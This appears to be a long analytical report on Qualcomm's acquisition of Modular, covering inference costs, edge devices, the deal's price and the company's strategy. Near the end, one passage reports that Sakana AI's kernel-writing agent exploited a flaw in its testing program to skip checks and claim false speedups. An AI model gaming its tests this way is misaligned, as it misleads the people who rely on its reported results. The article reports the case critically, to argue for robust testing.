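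Better software can provide that extra speed. On the Cloud AI 100 Ultra, Reyes and colleagues use speculative decoding, in which a small model predicts the next three tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. The chip therefore reads the large model's parameters only once for the whole group. If each pass produces 2.5 tokens on average and takes 25 percent longer than normal, the chip generates tokens twice as fast, and the chip cost in the example falls from 83 to 42 cents. The gain is smaller on a busy server, where the chip already processes many users' tokens each time it reads the parameters.

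Power use matters much more when a data center can't get more electricity. According to GamesBeat's *Qualcomm marches into the data center with AI chips*, an AI200 or AI250 rack uses 160 kilowatts, so a site with 16 megawatts for computing could run 100 of them. Suppose instead that the site has 16,000 of the example's chips, each using one kilowatt, and sells all its tokens for $1 per million. After paying for chips and electricity, it earns about $73 million a year. If the chips used half the power at the same price and speed, the operator could install 32,000 and earn about $157 million. The $84 million increase is more than seven times the site's electricity bill.

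Qualcomm's argument is therefore strongest for operators that have plenty of demand and money but can't get more power. Many large data centers are now in that position. According to the analyst firm Constellation Research, Amon has said that generating the most tokens with the least power is Qualcomm's "right to play". The firm also notes that Amazon and Google often promote their own chips on performance per watt, so Qualcomm has to beat them on that measure.

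Nobody outside Qualcomm can yet check how well its accelerators perform. ABI Research points out that many of the performance figures from the investor day are Qualcomm's own estimates, and recommends that the company submit its accelerators to independent tests such as MLPerf. Modular's software also makes Nvidia's and AMD's chips faster. If it sped up every maker's chips equally, inference would become cheaper but Qualcomm's accelerators would be no more competitive. To give Qualcomm an advantage, Modular has to improve Qualcomm's chips more than its rivals' chips, or make Qualcomm's easier to adopt.

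### Which revenue depends on Modular

Qualcomm's data-center products differ greatly in how much they need Modular:

| Product | Need for Modular | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI200, AI250 and AI300 accelerators | High | Most customers can't afford to port their own software |
| C1000 processor | Low, except with HBC attached | It mainly runs ordinary programs |
| Custom silicon | Very low | Hyperscalers have their own software teams |
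| Connectivity | None | It moves data and doesn't run models |

Modular matters most for the accelerators because Qualcomm hopes to sell the same design to many companies, each with its own models and tools. Qualcomm also plans an optional version of the C1000 with HBC attached so that the processor can run AI models itself, which the product announcement calls "CPU-based inference". That version would also need AI software.

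Qualcomm's custom silicon orders from hyperscalers don't depend on Modular, because a hyperscaler has usually decided how to program a custom chip before production starts. Amazon, for example, already has software for its own accelerators and doesn't need Modular to use a chip that Qualcomm builds to its specification. But Modular might help Qualcomm win extra business from hyperscalers. Amazon might want Modular's tools for its cloud customers, and Pialis said that hyperscalers and other customers called on the morning of the announcement to ask how they could start using Modular's technology. ABI Research thinks the software could also make it easier for hyperscalers to install Qualcomm's racks beside their own custom chips.

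Custom silicon is the largest part of Qualcomm's $5 billion data-center target for fiscal 2027, so Qualcomm would still get most of that revenue if Modular's software failed. In July, Palkhiwala told analysts that Qualcomm had purchase orders from both custom silicon customers and had started making the chips. He also said the gross margin on this work would be "significantly lower" than on Qualcomm's usual chips, though in June he had said "slightly below". He expected the work to reduce the chip division's gross margin by 1.5 to 2 percentage points. Accelerators sold under Qualcomm's own brand could be more profitable, but they need better software to sell widely.

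Few customers have committed to the accelerators so far. Baburajan K (2026) reports in *Qualcomm FY2026 Revenue Falls 2% to $43.24 Billion* that Qualcomm has three customers for custom silicon and accelerators combined, including Amazon. Two are presumably the hyperscalers buying custom silicon, and the third is probably HUMAIN. If so, HUMAIN was still the only large accelerator customer in November. The 200 megawatts it plans to install would power about 1,250 racks if all the power went to them.

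HUMAIN's early racks probably run mainly on Qualcomm's older software, since in August Modular could run only GPT-2 on the AI200. Much of the accelerator revenue in fiscal 2027 is also likely to come from systems that run mainly on the older software. Qualcomm expects its total data-center revenue to reach a rate of $7 billion a year by the end of that fiscal year, according to Baburajan K, but reaching that rate would be little evidence of Modular's contribution.

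ABI Research suggests that Qualcomm could get results sooner by putting its racks in Modular Cloud and selling access by the token. Developers could then try the chips without buying or porting anything, and anyone could measure their speed. Modular already plans to offer Qualcomm's accelerators there. This would be a useful test of the software but would probably bring in little money at first.

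Larger sales that depend on Modular can't begin until customers have tested the AI250, so they are unlikely before fiscal 2028, which starts in late September 2027. Modular is already adding to Qualcomm's costs. In July, Palkhiwala named it as one reason operating expenses would be about $2.7 billion in the following quarter.

Qualcomm's chip division normally has a gross margin of 48 to 50 percent. At 49 percent, Qualcomm would need about $6.3 billion in sales that it wouldn't have made with its old software to earn back the $3.1 billion it paid, before counting the cost of running Modular. That is more than it hopes to take in from all its data-center products in fiscal 2027, so accelerators alone are unlikely to repay the purchase before fiscal 2029.

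## What would developers, device makers, cloud providers and model creators gain?

Developers and industrial equipment makers would probably gain the most. They have to prepare AI models separately for each kind of device, and few of them employ specialists who can write kernels. Large cloud companies and model creators can already do that work themselves or get a chipmaker to help.

Nearly all of Qualcomm's chip revenue still comes from phones, cars, PCs and other edge devices, so shared software could reach the most customers there, but Modular's software is least developed for those devices.

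### Developers

Qualcomm sells its edge chips mainly as Snapdragon, for phones, PCs and cars, and Dragonwing, for factory equipment, robots and other industrial products. Many of these chips contain a Hexagon NPU, but the tools for using it differ by device. Developers usually use Windows ML or ONNX Runtime on a Windows laptop, and ExecuTorch or TensorFlow Lite on an Android phone. These tools sit on top of AI Engine Direct, Qualcomm's own lower-level software. TWIML's *Snapdragon Summit 2025*, a report from a machine-learning media company, found that the tools were maturing and that Snapdragon NPUs had become easier to use within a year. Dragonwing devices mostly run Linux, and car software also has to meet safety rules.

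Qualcomm AI Hub, a website for developers, already hides some of these differences. Developers can download a model that Qualcomm has prepared, or upload their own and choose a device. The service converts the model, runs it on a real device in Qualcomm's lab and reports how much time and memory it used. Qualcomm therefore had part of a common workflow before it bought Modular. But AI Hub supports only Qualcomm's chips, and a model with an unusual operation may still need a kernel that Qualcomm hasn't written.

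If Modular's software ran on all these devices, a developer could write that kernel in Mojo and use the same model description on a cloud GPU and a laptop. Qualcomm would gain more applications that use its NPUs, which would give people a reason to buy devices with its chips.

Qualcomm had already bought three companies to attract developers. Nakul Duggal, who runs its car, industrial and robotics businesses, described them at the June investor day, according to Qualcomm's transcript. Foundries.io makes software for managing industrial Linux devices, and Edge Impulse makes tools for training and tuning small models. Arduino sells inexpensive circuit boards for building electronics. Developers can build a prototype on the UNO Q, its first board with a Dragonwing chip, released in October 2025, and then move to a Dragonwing module for the finished product.

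Duggal said Arduino brought Qualcomm 33 million developers. That is more than four times the number of developers Nvidia reports for its software tools, but many Arduino users are students and hobbyists who may never run an AI model. Modular would have to give Arduino users a reason to use Qualcomm's NPUs.

### Moving one model to two devices

Suppose a company that makes packing machines has a language model with 4 billion parameters, which answers technicians' questions about faults. The model runs on a rented cloud GPU. The company also wants it on the technicians' Snapdragon laptops and on a Dragonwing device inside each machine, because some factories have poor internet connections. These figures are illustrative:

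| | Cloud GPU | Laptop | Factory device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 80 GB | 16 GB, shared with Windows | 4 GB, shared with control software |
| Memory bandwidth | 3,000 GB/s | 130 GB/s | 25 GB/s |
| Bits per parameter | 16 | 4 | 4 |
| Size of the model | 8 GB | 2 GB | 2 GB |
| Most tokens per second for one user | 375 | 65 | 12 |

The engineers have to shrink the model because 8 gigabytes won't fit on the factory device and would be slow on the laptop. They store each parameter in 4 bits. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so the parameters become less exact, and the model might start giving technicians the wrong pressure setting. To check for this, the engineers have to ask the original and the smaller version the same questions and compare the answers. If the smaller version makes too many mistakes, they can keep its most sensitive layers at 8 bits, which takes more memory.

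Memory is tight on the factory device even after that. If the control software uses 1.8 gigabytes and the model uses 2 gigabytes, only 0.2 gigabytes remain for the KV cache. At 130 kilobytes per token, that holds a conversation of about 1,500 tokens, which a fault log and two pages of the manual could fill. The company has to limit the conversation, choose a smaller model or buy a device with more memory.

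Modular's software would remove some of the work if it fully supported all three chips:

| Step | Today | With Modular on every chip |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the model | Convert it for each device's tools | Keep one description |
| Supply a missing kernel | Wait for Qualcomm, or change the model | Write it in Mojo and tune it for each chip |
| Compile | Learn a separate tool for each device | Use one tool for every chip |
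| Shrink the model | Choose a number format and limit the damage | Same |
| Fit it into memory | Set limits for each device | Same |
| Test accuracy, speed and heat | Repeat on each device | Same |
| Install and update | Package it for Windows and for Linux | Same |

If the first three steps took four of the ten weeks needed for each device, removing them would save 40 percent of the time. The company would still need people who understand how to shrink and test models.

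Even on a data-center card, Reyes and colleagues had to do much of the remaining work. They checked Gemma 4's output on the Cloud AI 100 Ultra against a 16-bit reference version, then converted the model's parameters, which took up about 60 gigabytes at 16 bits, to a 6-bit format.

### Device makers

A PC maker that sells laptops with Intel, AMD and Qualcomm chips has to get each AI feature working on three different NPUs, or leave some customers without it. Companies that design laptops for several brands have the same problem. Modular's software doesn't solve it yet, because the list of supported chips Modular published in August didn't include Intel's or AMD's laptop NPUs. Microsoft's Windows ML supports chips from all three companies, so PC makers that sell only Windows machines already have a reasonable alternative.

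Industrial customers have more to gain. Duggal counts 38,000 of them, and most are presumably too small to employ kernel engineers. Their products can contain several kinds of chip. Duggal described a robot as three computers, one for reasoning, one for planning movements and one for reflexes, such as tightening the grip on a paper cup as it fills with water. Shared software could help with the first two, but reflexes need a guaranteed response within milliseconds, and software built to serve language models is poorly suited to that.

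Carmakers have to maintain a car's software for a decade or more, often across several generations of chip. Duggal said Qualcomm's cockpit chips already run models with 30 billion parameters. Around 2028, Qualcomm plans to offer carmakers accelerators with second-generation HBC, the technology that puts a processor under its memory. Amon said the company was also building a version for phones. If those products arrive, engineers could reuse some of their data center HBC kernels in cars and phones. That reuse would be a stronger reason for one software platform than anything Qualcomm sells today.

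In return, Qualcomm hopes to sell more chips for devices other than phones. It aims for more than $14 billion from PCs, wearables, industrial equipment, networking and robots in fiscal 2029, about twice the fiscal 2026 figure. Sales would have to grow about 25 percent a year, compared with 8 percent in fiscal 2026. Palkhiwala based the target mainly on demand for AI devices and a larger sales network. Better software might help, but he didn't say how much of the growth depended on it.

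### Cloud providers and the work they could hand to devices

Cloud providers would gain a common set of tools for their different accelerators, which matters most to those without large software teams. Qualcomm also wants cloud providers to share work with their customers' devices. Amon told investors that major AI companies were asking to move work to the edge because they had "a better use" for some of their cloud tokens.

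Whether a cloud provider gains from moving work to phones and laptops depends on how busy its cloud is. If it has more requests than it can handle, it can let those devices answer the easy ones and use its accelerators for work that earns more. If it has spare capacity and charges by the token, it loses a sale whenever a laptop does the work. The customer saves money in both cases, and Qualcomm can sell a more powerful laptop chip.

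AI agents make the potential savings larger. Amon estimated at the Computex trade show in Taipei that an agent uses about 100 times as many tokens per task as an ordinary chatbot exchange, according to an automatically written report of his speech (Barchart, 2026). Suppose an agent's task takes 50 requests at 10 cents each in the cloud, for a total of $5. If a laptop handles the 20 easiest, the cloud bill falls to $3, and the laptop's electricity costs much less than a cent.

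The laptop is slower, though. If each of its 20 answers is 500 tokens long, generating them at 65 tokens a second takes about two and a half minutes, plus the time to read the requests. Its small model will also make more mistakes. If the cloud has to redo five of the 20 requests, the bill rises to $3.50 and the saving falls from 40 to 30 percent. The software that decides where to send each request therefore has to be good at recognizing which ones are easy.

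Qualcomm has demonstrated this several times:

| Event in 2026 | Task | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Computex | Writing code | 1.4 million fewer tokens, 60 percent lower cost |
| Computex | Making a webpage | 30 percent fewer tokens, a quarter of the cost |
| Investor day | Researching a subject and making a webpage | Same outcome, with savings that vary by prompt |

At the investor day, one computer sent every task to Claude Opus 4.6, a large cloud model from Anthropic, while the other split the work between local and cloud models. Amon said savings ranged from 10 to 50 percent depending on the prompt, and that he had "just picked a very simple example". Qualcomm chose all the tasks, so the results show that splitting work can save money, but not how much a typical user would save.

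Using fewer tokens also explains only part of the 75 percent cost reduction in the Computex webpage result. At the same price per token, 30 percent fewer tokens would cut the cost by 30 percent. The remaining tokens must have cost, on average, a little over a third as much per token as before, because some came from the laptop, a cheaper cloud model or both. A customer can switch to a cheaper cloud model without buying a Snapdragon laptop.

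Qualcomm's demonstrations aren't evidence for Modular's software, because Qualcomm gave them before it had brought that software to Snapdragon. Splitting work between a laptop and the cloud doesn't strictly require Modular's software either, because the two usually run different models, and the program that chooses between them only has to send each model a request in a form it accepts. Modular could make both models easier to prepare, but Qualcomm still needs good software for choosing between them.

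Qualcomm expects devices and the cloud to share AI inference. Kedar Kondap, who runs its PC and gaming business, said in September that the goal was to run each piece of inference in the right place, according to 안's *퀄컴 "AI 다음 전장은 PC"…'에이전틱 PC' 전면에* (2026). He argued that sending every token to the cloud makes no economic sense, and that delay, privacy and unreliable connections are further reasons to keep some work on the device. He wants the PC at the center of this setup because it has enough memory and sustained computing power to run large models.

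### Model creators and the Hugging Face agreement

Companies that release open models usually make them run well on Nvidia's GPUs first. Running a model on a Snapdragon phone takes more work, which Qualcomm does for some popular models. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told Qualcomm's investors that the two companies had brought Meta's Llama models to Snapdragon. Smaller model creators are less likely to get that help. With shared software, they could build a model once in MAX and offer it on many devices, and Qualcomm would be able to show new models on its chips sooner.

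Memory would still limit which models people could use. Lilly (2026) reports in *Qualcomm’s NPU Upgrade Unlocks Massive 30B Parameter AI Models For Next-Gen Phones* that Qualcomm's latest phone NPU supports mixture-of-experts models with up to 30 billion parameters. At 4 bits per parameter, a 30-billion-parameter model takes up 15 gigabytes, which is more than many phones' total memory. The phone has to store all the experts, even those it rarely uses. Phone makers are unlikely to add more memory for a feature that few buyers have asked for, especially while a shortage keeps memory expensive.

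To reach model creators and developers together, Qualcomm (2026) announced a wider partnership with Hugging Face on the same day as the Modular purchase. It has three parts:

- Hugging Face plans to run some of its storage and inference services on Dragonfly hardware, where its users could also run their own models.
- An AI agent would prepare models from the site for Qualcomm's chips, from phones to data-center racks.
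- The companies plan a system in which agents divide their work between devices and the cloud, based on speed, cost and privacy.

Developers would also get Modular's tools through Hugging Face, which then had 16 million developers and more than 3 million open models, so the partnership could give Modular a far larger audience than it had alone. Qualcomm's customers would get Hugging Face's paid PRO subscription.

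Almost everything in the announcement is a plan, and the companies gave no dates, prices or quantities of hardware. Amon went further on stage and said the agent would prepare "all models" for Qualcomm's chips. That can't be true of phones, because many models on Hugging Face are too large for them. Nvidia's agreement in September to buy Hugging Face makes the partnership even less certain. Nvidia would have little reason to let the site create demand for Dragonfly, though it might let the site keep supporting Snapdragon, since Nvidia doesn't sell phone chips.

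### Lattner's operating system

Lattner told investors in June that Modular's platform would "grow into a full operating system" for data centers and edge devices. An ordinary operating system, such as Windows or Android, manages the processors and memory of one device. Lattner wants one that is "natively distributed", so it would presumably treat a user's phone, PC and cloud accelerators as a single pool and decide where each job runs. He said the work would start in the data center, which remained Modular's core focus, and gave no date for the rest.

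Qualcomm has a commercial reason to want this. It supplies chips for phones, but Google controls Android and its app store. Amon argued that AI agents were weakening that control because users would ask an agent for something instead of opening an app. He argued that this would make it easier for new operating systems to enter the market, and said Qualcomm might have "an Android moment" with Modular, and perhaps even a Linux one.

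Android and Linux spread because many companies could use them on their own hardware, and both took years to attract applications. A new operating system would also need security, drivers and a way to control what each program may do, none of which Modular has built a business on. Google and Microsoft, two of Qualcomm's most important partners, have their own operating systems to protect. For the foreseeable future, Modular's software is therefore more likely to run on top of Windows, Android and Linux than to replace them. Modular didn't include an operating system in its August conference announcement.

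### What had shipped

By December 2026, developers could use Modular's language and its software for GPUs, but most of the plans for edge devices were unfinished. The latest announcements, mostly from August and September, put them at these stages:

| Product or plan | Latest announced state |
|---|---|
| Mojo 1.0 | Released in August, with all its source code |
| Mojo on Windows | Works through a Linux layer, with a native version in development |
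| Modular's software on Snapdragon | Work had begun by 23 September |
| Linux on Snapdragon X2 laptops | Early preview for developers in September |
| Hugging Face's agent for Qualcomm chips | Planned in June |
| Operating system | Planned in June, with no date |

안 reports that Microsoft is helping with the Windows version of Mojo, which should make it easier to write AI applications for Snapdragon PCs. The Linux preview for Snapdragon X2 may be useful sooner, because Mojo already runs on Linux. The preview supports the Hexagon NPU, according to Qualcomm's *Announcing Linux on Snapdragon X2 Series Early Developer Preview* (2026).

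### Can one platform cover both?

Amon says Qualcomm's products range from less than 2 milliwatts to about 200 kilowatts, a 100-million-fold difference. No single piece of tuned code will work well across that whole range. But some products with very different power needs share some hardware design. The Cloud AI 100 Ultra, for example, uses Hexagon cores, as do some of Qualcomm's lower-power chips.

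The card has 128 gigabytes of memory, performs 870 trillion operations a second and draws up to 150 watts, according to Qualcomm's *Innodisk Corporation APEX-X100-Q00*, a product page for a computer that contains it. It has four chips, so each can be compared with the NPU in a recent Snapdragon laptop:

| | Laptop NPU | One of the card's four chips |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per second | 80 trillion | About 218 trillion |
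| Memory | Shared with the PC, often 16 or 32 GB | 32 GB |
| Power | Limited by a battery and a small fan | About 38 watts |

One of these chips is closer in memory and speed to a good laptop than to a modern data-center GPU, and programming it is also more like programming a laptop chip. A GPU moves much of its data between slow and fast memory automatically, but on the Cloud AI 100 Ultra, the programmer has to copy each piece into fast memory at the right time. The programmer also divides each job among 16 cores per chip, rather than into the large groups of threads that GPUs use. Reyes and colleagues have already dealt with these differences, so some of their kernels should be easier to adapt to Snapdragon than kernels written for GPUs.

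Their method for simple operations is especially useful here. The programmer writes what should happen to each number, such as adding two of them, and separate code for each chip divides the work. But Reyes and colleagues call the integration an "early step" toward common software from edge to cloud.

Qualcomm's newer data-center products will have less in common with its laptop chips. The memory bandwidth it claims for the AI250 is about 1,000 times that of the example laptop. Kernels designed around slow memory would waste most of that bandwidth.

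Much of MAX's serving software is also designed for many users and many machines, but a phone usually has one user. Software on a phone has to save the battery, avoid overheating and share the NPU with the camera, and Modular hasn't shown that MAX can do any of these.

At the bottom of the range, the original Arduino Uno boards have 2 kilobytes of working memory, too little to hold the KV cache for even one token in the packing company's model. They can run only tiny models, such as one that recognizes a vibration pattern, and Edge Impulse's tools already serve them. Modular's platform could plausibly cover PCs, phones, cars, larger robots and data centers with one language, one compiler and one way of describing models, but engineers would still have to tune the most demanding kernels for each kind of chip.

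## Why buy Modular instead of building the software or staying partners?

Qualcomm was working with Modular before the purchase, so it didn't have to buy the company to use its software. Owning Modular lets Qualcomm direct Modular's engineers and stops a competitor from buying the company. The price was far higher than other chipmakers are known to have paid for similar companies, and AI agents that write kernels may make part of what Qualcomm bought less valuable.

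### Four ways to get the software

Amon told investors in June that Qualcomm's "journey with Modular" had begun more than a year earlier and that it had taken a lot to convince Lattner and his team, according to Qualcomm's transcript. So the two companies were in contact before September 2025, when investors valued Modular at $1.6 billion. Lattner may not have been willing to sell at that point, and Amon didn't say when he first proposed a purchase. *Qualcomm Buys Buzzy Chip Startup Modular for Nearly $4 Billion* cites a 2025 profile in which Lattner argued that the industry's software problem was "structural" and that someone had to solve it outside big tech companies.

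Qualcomm had three alternatives to buying Modular:

| | Time | Control | Cost | Compiler engineers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build alone | Probably years | Full | Perhaps $150 million a year | Qualcomm has to recruit them |
| Rely on open tools | Available now | Shared with other companies | Free, apart from adapting them to Qualcomm's chips | Qualcomm still needs its own |
| Stay partners | Already under way | Limited to what the contract covers | Fees | Modular's, shared with its other customers |
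| Buy Modular | Already under way | Full | $3.1 billion, plus salaries | Modular's, if they stay |

Building alone would have been much cheaper. A team of 150, about the size of Modular's whole staff, would cost $150 million a year at a generous $1 million each. Modular had raised only $380 million in total, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), and $250 million of that arrived nine months before the deal, so it had probably not spent it all. Qualcomm paid $3.1 billion, about eight times what Modular had raised. It also has to pay Modular's staff from now on, as it would have paid its own team, so the purchase price was mostly for getting the software sooner.

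Lattner told investors that Modular had spent four and a half years on its platform. At that pace, a Qualcomm team starting in June 2026 would finish around the end of 2030, two years or more after the AI300 is due to reach customers for testing. Qualcomm could have gone faster because it already had a compiler and kernels for its own chips. But it had much less to build on for software that also runs well on Nvidia's and AMD's GPUs, and its managers would have found it hard to justify paying engineers to speed up competitors' products.

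Recruiting the team would also have been difficult. Few people have built a production compiler for AI chips, and most of them work for Nvidia, Google, AMD, Apple or a start-up like Modular. Lattner created LLVM and helped create MLIR, and many of these engineers use those tools every day. Engineers who wouldn't otherwise consider Qualcomm may therefore want to work for him.

Qualcomm already relied on open tools and plans to keep supporting them. PyTorch, vLLM and the Triton language are free, and developers know them. But Qualcomm still has to write the compiler and the fast kernels underneath, and it shares control of the tools with companies that have other priorities, including Nvidia. Triton's design also suits GPUs better than it suits Qualcomm's accelerators.

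Staying partners is the hardest alternative to dismiss, because the partnership was working. Engineers from Modular and Qualcomm needed up to six months to get Gemma 4 running on the Cloud AI 100 Ultra. The article describing the result appeared three weeks after the purchase closed, so they must have done most of that work before then.

But Qualcomm wants a new accelerator ready every year, with software that is fast from the first day. As a partner, it would have had to show Modular its unfinished designs and then compete with other customers for Modular's time. Another company could also have bought Modular. When Bloomberg Law reported the talks, it noted that chipmakers of all sizes were looking for this kind of technology and talent. If AMD had bought Modular, Qualcomm might have lost both its partner and more than a year of work.

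Qualcomm could have reduced these risks by signing a long contract and buying a minority stake. It has a division for such investments, which made a pretax profit of $768 million in the June quarter (Qualcomm, 2026). At the September 2025 valuation, a fifth of Modular would have cost $320 million, about a tenth of the final price. Other chipmakers would also have found it easier to trust Modular's neutrality. But a minority shareholder usually can't set the engineers' priorities, and can block a sale only if the other owners grant it that right.

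Palkhiwala said Qualcomm had made 35 acquisitions in five years and that it judges each by whether it speeds up something the company already planned to do. Buying Modular makes sense by that test. Whether the extra speed and control were worth paying nearly $3 billion more than a stake would have cost depends mostly on how many accelerators Qualcomm can sell.

### Was the price too high?

The announced price of about $3.9 billion was 2.4 times Modular's valuation nine months earlier. Qualcomm paid in shares, and its share price fell, so the multiple was down to 1.9 by the time the deal closed. Neither multiple is extraordinary, because valuations of AI companies rose quickly in that period and buyers normally pay extra for control.

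The price is high for a company of Modular's size, at about $21 million for each of its roughly 150 employees. Neither company gave Modular's revenue when they announced the deal. If Qualcomm had paid 20 times annual revenue, a high price even for a fast-growing software company, Modular would need sales of $155 million a year, or about $1 million per employee. Modular is unlikely to have sold that much, since it opened its cloud service to the public only in August 2026, so Qualcomm was almost certainly paying for future chip sales.

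Qualcomm needs about $6.3 billion in extra sales to earn back the price, not counting Modular's running costs. That would take a little over three years if Modular's software added $2 billion of accelerator sales a year, and almost 13 years if it added only $500 million a year.

Qualcomm's accounts will eventually divide the price between assets it can identify, such as Modular's technology, and goodwill, which is whatever remains. In July it was too early for that division. Qualcomm's other recent purchases suggest that goodwill will be the larger part:

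| Purchase | Price in the accounts | Goodwill |
|---|---|---|
| Alphawave | $2.3 billion | $2.2 billion |
| Seven smaller businesses, combined | $1.1 billion | $737 million |

Accounting rules don't allow a buyer to list a skilled workforce as a separate asset, so its value ends up in goodwill. Qualcomm gives Alphawave's workforce as a main reason for the $2.2 billion in goodwill, so the large figure doesn't mean that Qualcomm overpaid. But employees can leave, which explains why Qualcomm tied about $700 million of the shares it issued for Modular to four years of service.

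### What similar companies cost

Other chipmakers have bought companies that make AI compilers, but usually small ones, and they have rarely published the price:

| Buyer | Company | Year | Price | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD | Nod.ai | 2023 | Not public | Its co-founder Anush Elangovan went on to lead AI software at AMD |
| Nvidia | OctoAI | 2024 | About $250 million, according to press reports | OctoAI closed its cloud service within weeks |
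| AMD | Brium | 2025 | Not public | Its small team joined AMD |

OctoAI resembled Modular most closely. Its founders had created TVM, an open-source compiler that prepares models for many makers' chips, and the company later added a cloud service for running models. Nvidia paid roughly twice the $132 million or so that investors had put into OctoAI, while Qualcomm paid roughly eight times what investors had put into Modular. Timing explains part of the difference, since OctoAI sold for well below its 2021 valuation while Modular's value was rising. Modular also had a newer language and well-known customers. Even so, Qualcomm paid about 12 times what Nvidia had paid for a company in the same line of business.

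AMD's experience suggests that buying compiler engineers helps, but slowly. Three years after buying Nod.ai, AMD has much better software, but it still hasn't matched CUDA, even though AMD had far more data-center accelerators in use than Qualcomm has.

At the investor day, Miscioscia, the Daiwa analyst, mentioned VMware, which is a more hopeful comparison. VMware's software lets customers run the same programs on servers from different makers, much as Modular's does for AI chips. EMC, which made data-storage equipment, bought VMware in 2004 for about $635 million, and Broadcom paid more than $60 billion for it in 2023. But unlike Modular, VMware already led a fast-growing market when EMC bought it. Many similar bets on software have also failed, and those are less well known.

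Qualcomm has a fairly good record with the engineering teams it buys. In 2021 it paid $1.4 billion for Nuvia, a start-up founded by former Apple chip designers. The team's processor cores reached PCs three years later and have since spread to phones and cars, and Qualcomm is designing the C1000 server processor around them. The purchase also led to a long legal dispute with Arm, which licenses the underlying technology. A jury found in December 2024 that Qualcomm's license covered the processors, though Arm has appealed. Software doesn't have to be manufactured, so Modular's work could benefit Qualcomm sooner than Nuvia's did.

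Around the time of the Modular deal, several outlets reported that Qualcomm was also trying to buy Tenstorrent, a start-up that designs AI accelerators. Rallies' *Qualcomm Nears $4 Billion Modular Acquisition, Eyes $14B AI Chip Expansion* put the possible price at $8 billion to $10 billion, but NAND Research, an analyst firm, called the pursuit unconfirmed. There is no sign that it led to a deal. Qualcomm's July filing doesn't list Tenstorrent among its acquisitions. Qualcomm also had 1,070 million shares outstanding in early November, almost the same number as just after it bought Modular, whereas paying even the lower price in stock would have added about 47 million shares at around $170 each. Buying Tenstorrent would also have meant more work for Modular's engineers, because Tenstorrent has its own chip design and software.

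### Could AI agents write the kernels instead?

Modular is valuable partly because writing fast kernels for a new chip takes scarce experts many months. If an AI agent can do this in a few hours, a customer could have it rewrite CUDA code for Qualcomm's chips and wouldn't need a portable layer.

AI models have become much better at this work. In early 2025, Stanford researchers tested leading models on KernelBench, a set of 250 kernel-writing tasks, and the models matched PyTorch's speed on fewer than a fifth of the tasks. In January 2026, Anthropic said it had to replace a test it used to hire performance engineers because its Claude Opus 4.5 model did as well as the best applicants within the time limit. People with unlimited time could still beat the model, but Anthropic has released stronger models since.

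That test is relevant to Qualcomm because it involves speeding up a program on an imaginary accelerator that, like Qualcomm's chips, has fast memory the programmer manages by hand and carries out several instructions at once. The model couldn't have learned the accelerator's details from existing code. But optimizing one program is much easier than supporting a whole family of chips, which also need drivers, communication software and serving software.

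Porting between similar chips is easier still. Also in January 2026, a developer reported that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had ported a program's CUDA code to AMD's ROCm in about half an hour. Because ROCm resembles CUDA, this is weak evidence of how well an agent would port code to Qualcomm's accelerators.

The usual reply is that agents still need a language to write in, a compiler to translate the result and tests to check it. In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced that its agent had written kernels 10 to 100 times faster than the originals, but outside programmers found that one of them was slower. Sakana AI then admitted that the agent had found a flaw in the testing program that let it avoid some of the checks. A chipmaker that relies on agents therefore needs tests that are hard to cheat and that cover many models, input sizes and chips. Modular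 has spent years building such tests, and its engineers can judge whether a surprising result is real.

A shared language could also reduce the amount of code to check. If an agent writes 100 kernels separately for three chips, engineers have 300 programs to maintain. In Mojo, the three versions of a kernel can share much of their code, but engineers still have to test each version on its chip.

This reply is a better argument for compilers and tests in general than for Modular. LLVM, MLIR and Triton are free, and agents have been trained on far more CUDA code than Mojo code. A portable language also appeals to people because it saves them from writing the same kernel three times, which may not be a burden for an agent. Modular's collection of finished kernels is therefore likely to lose value as agents improve. Its compiler, its serving software and the people who understand them should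 keep more of their value, and agents could help those 150 people support many more chips.

Qualcomm seems to expect agents and Modular's tools to work together. Amon said the planned Hugging Face agent for preparing models would draw on the company's work with Modular.

Better agents would help Qualcomm even if they made Modular less valuable. In the earlier example, switching to a rival's cheaper accelerators required $10 million a year in engineering, so it was worthwhile only for companies that spent at least $50 million a year on chips. If agents cut the engineering cost to $2 million, companies that spent $10 million could switch too. Many more customers could then afford to try Qualcomm's accelerators, but they could try AMD's just as easily. Qualcomm might also have reached those customers without paying $3.1 billion for Modular.

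### How investors and analysts reacted

Qualcomm's shares fell 8 percent on 23 June, after news of the talks leaked, but Invezz's *Qualcomm eyes Modular AI deal as stock falls on tech selloff pressure* (2026) links the fall to a wider drop in technology shares. The shares jumped 14 percent after hours on 24 June, when Qualcomm also announced its $40 billion revenue target. That added about $30 billion to its market value, almost eight times the announced price of Modular. The purchase could explain most of that gain only if investors thought Modular was worth many times its price, so the revenue target is a much more likely cause.

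Qualcomm's shares had been up about 1.5 percent that morning, before Palkhiwala presented the target in the afternoon. The morning gain is closer to a reaction to Modular alone, but the shares often move that much on an ordinary day.

Analysts who commented on Modular itself mostly approved. NAND Research called the price "steep" compared with the company's last valuation, but thought Qualcomm was getting a scarce asset and the team behind it. It argued that attempts to challenge Nvidia with chips alone have repeatedly failed because software is the real constraint. In Constellation Research's *Qualcomm acquires Modular to add open software chops* (2026), Holger Mueller called the purchase a strategic move beyond hardware into platform software. Blanchard and Burke thought Modular could give Qualcomm the software it needs to compete with CUDA, but listed its integration among the things for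 investors to watch.

Opinions about Qualcomm's wider plans were more cautious. The investment bank Cantor Fitzgerald raised its price target for the shares from $150 to $200 on the day the Modular talks became public, according to TMGM's *Qualcomm Nears Acquisition of AI Chip Startup Modular Inc*. But it kept a neutral rating, and $200 was below the market price. Bernstein, a research firm, saw the logic of buying Tenstorrent but warned that combining the two companies would be risky. Blanchard and Burke called the new revenue targets "aggressive".

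## Can Modular stay open to rival chips under Qualcomm's ownership?

Modular's software will probably stay open to rival data-center chips as long as Qualcomm sells few of its own. The software makes it easier for customers to switch both to and from Qualcomm's chips, but Qualcomm has few data-center customers to lose. Modular has published much more of its code since the purchase closed, and it still supports Nvidia's and AMD's GPUs. But as of October 2026, other chipmakers had no formal say in how the software develops.

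### Who gains when customers can switch

Suppose customers run 100 AI workloads of equal size, with 80 on Nvidia's chips, 1 on Qualcomm's and 19 on other makers'. Portable software then lets customers choose again which chips to use for a tenth of each maker's workloads, or ten in all. Eight of those ten were running on Nvidia's chips and only 0.1 on Qualcomm's. Qualcomm therefore gains if it wins more than 1 percent of the ten, while Nvidia has to win back 80 percent to stay the same size.

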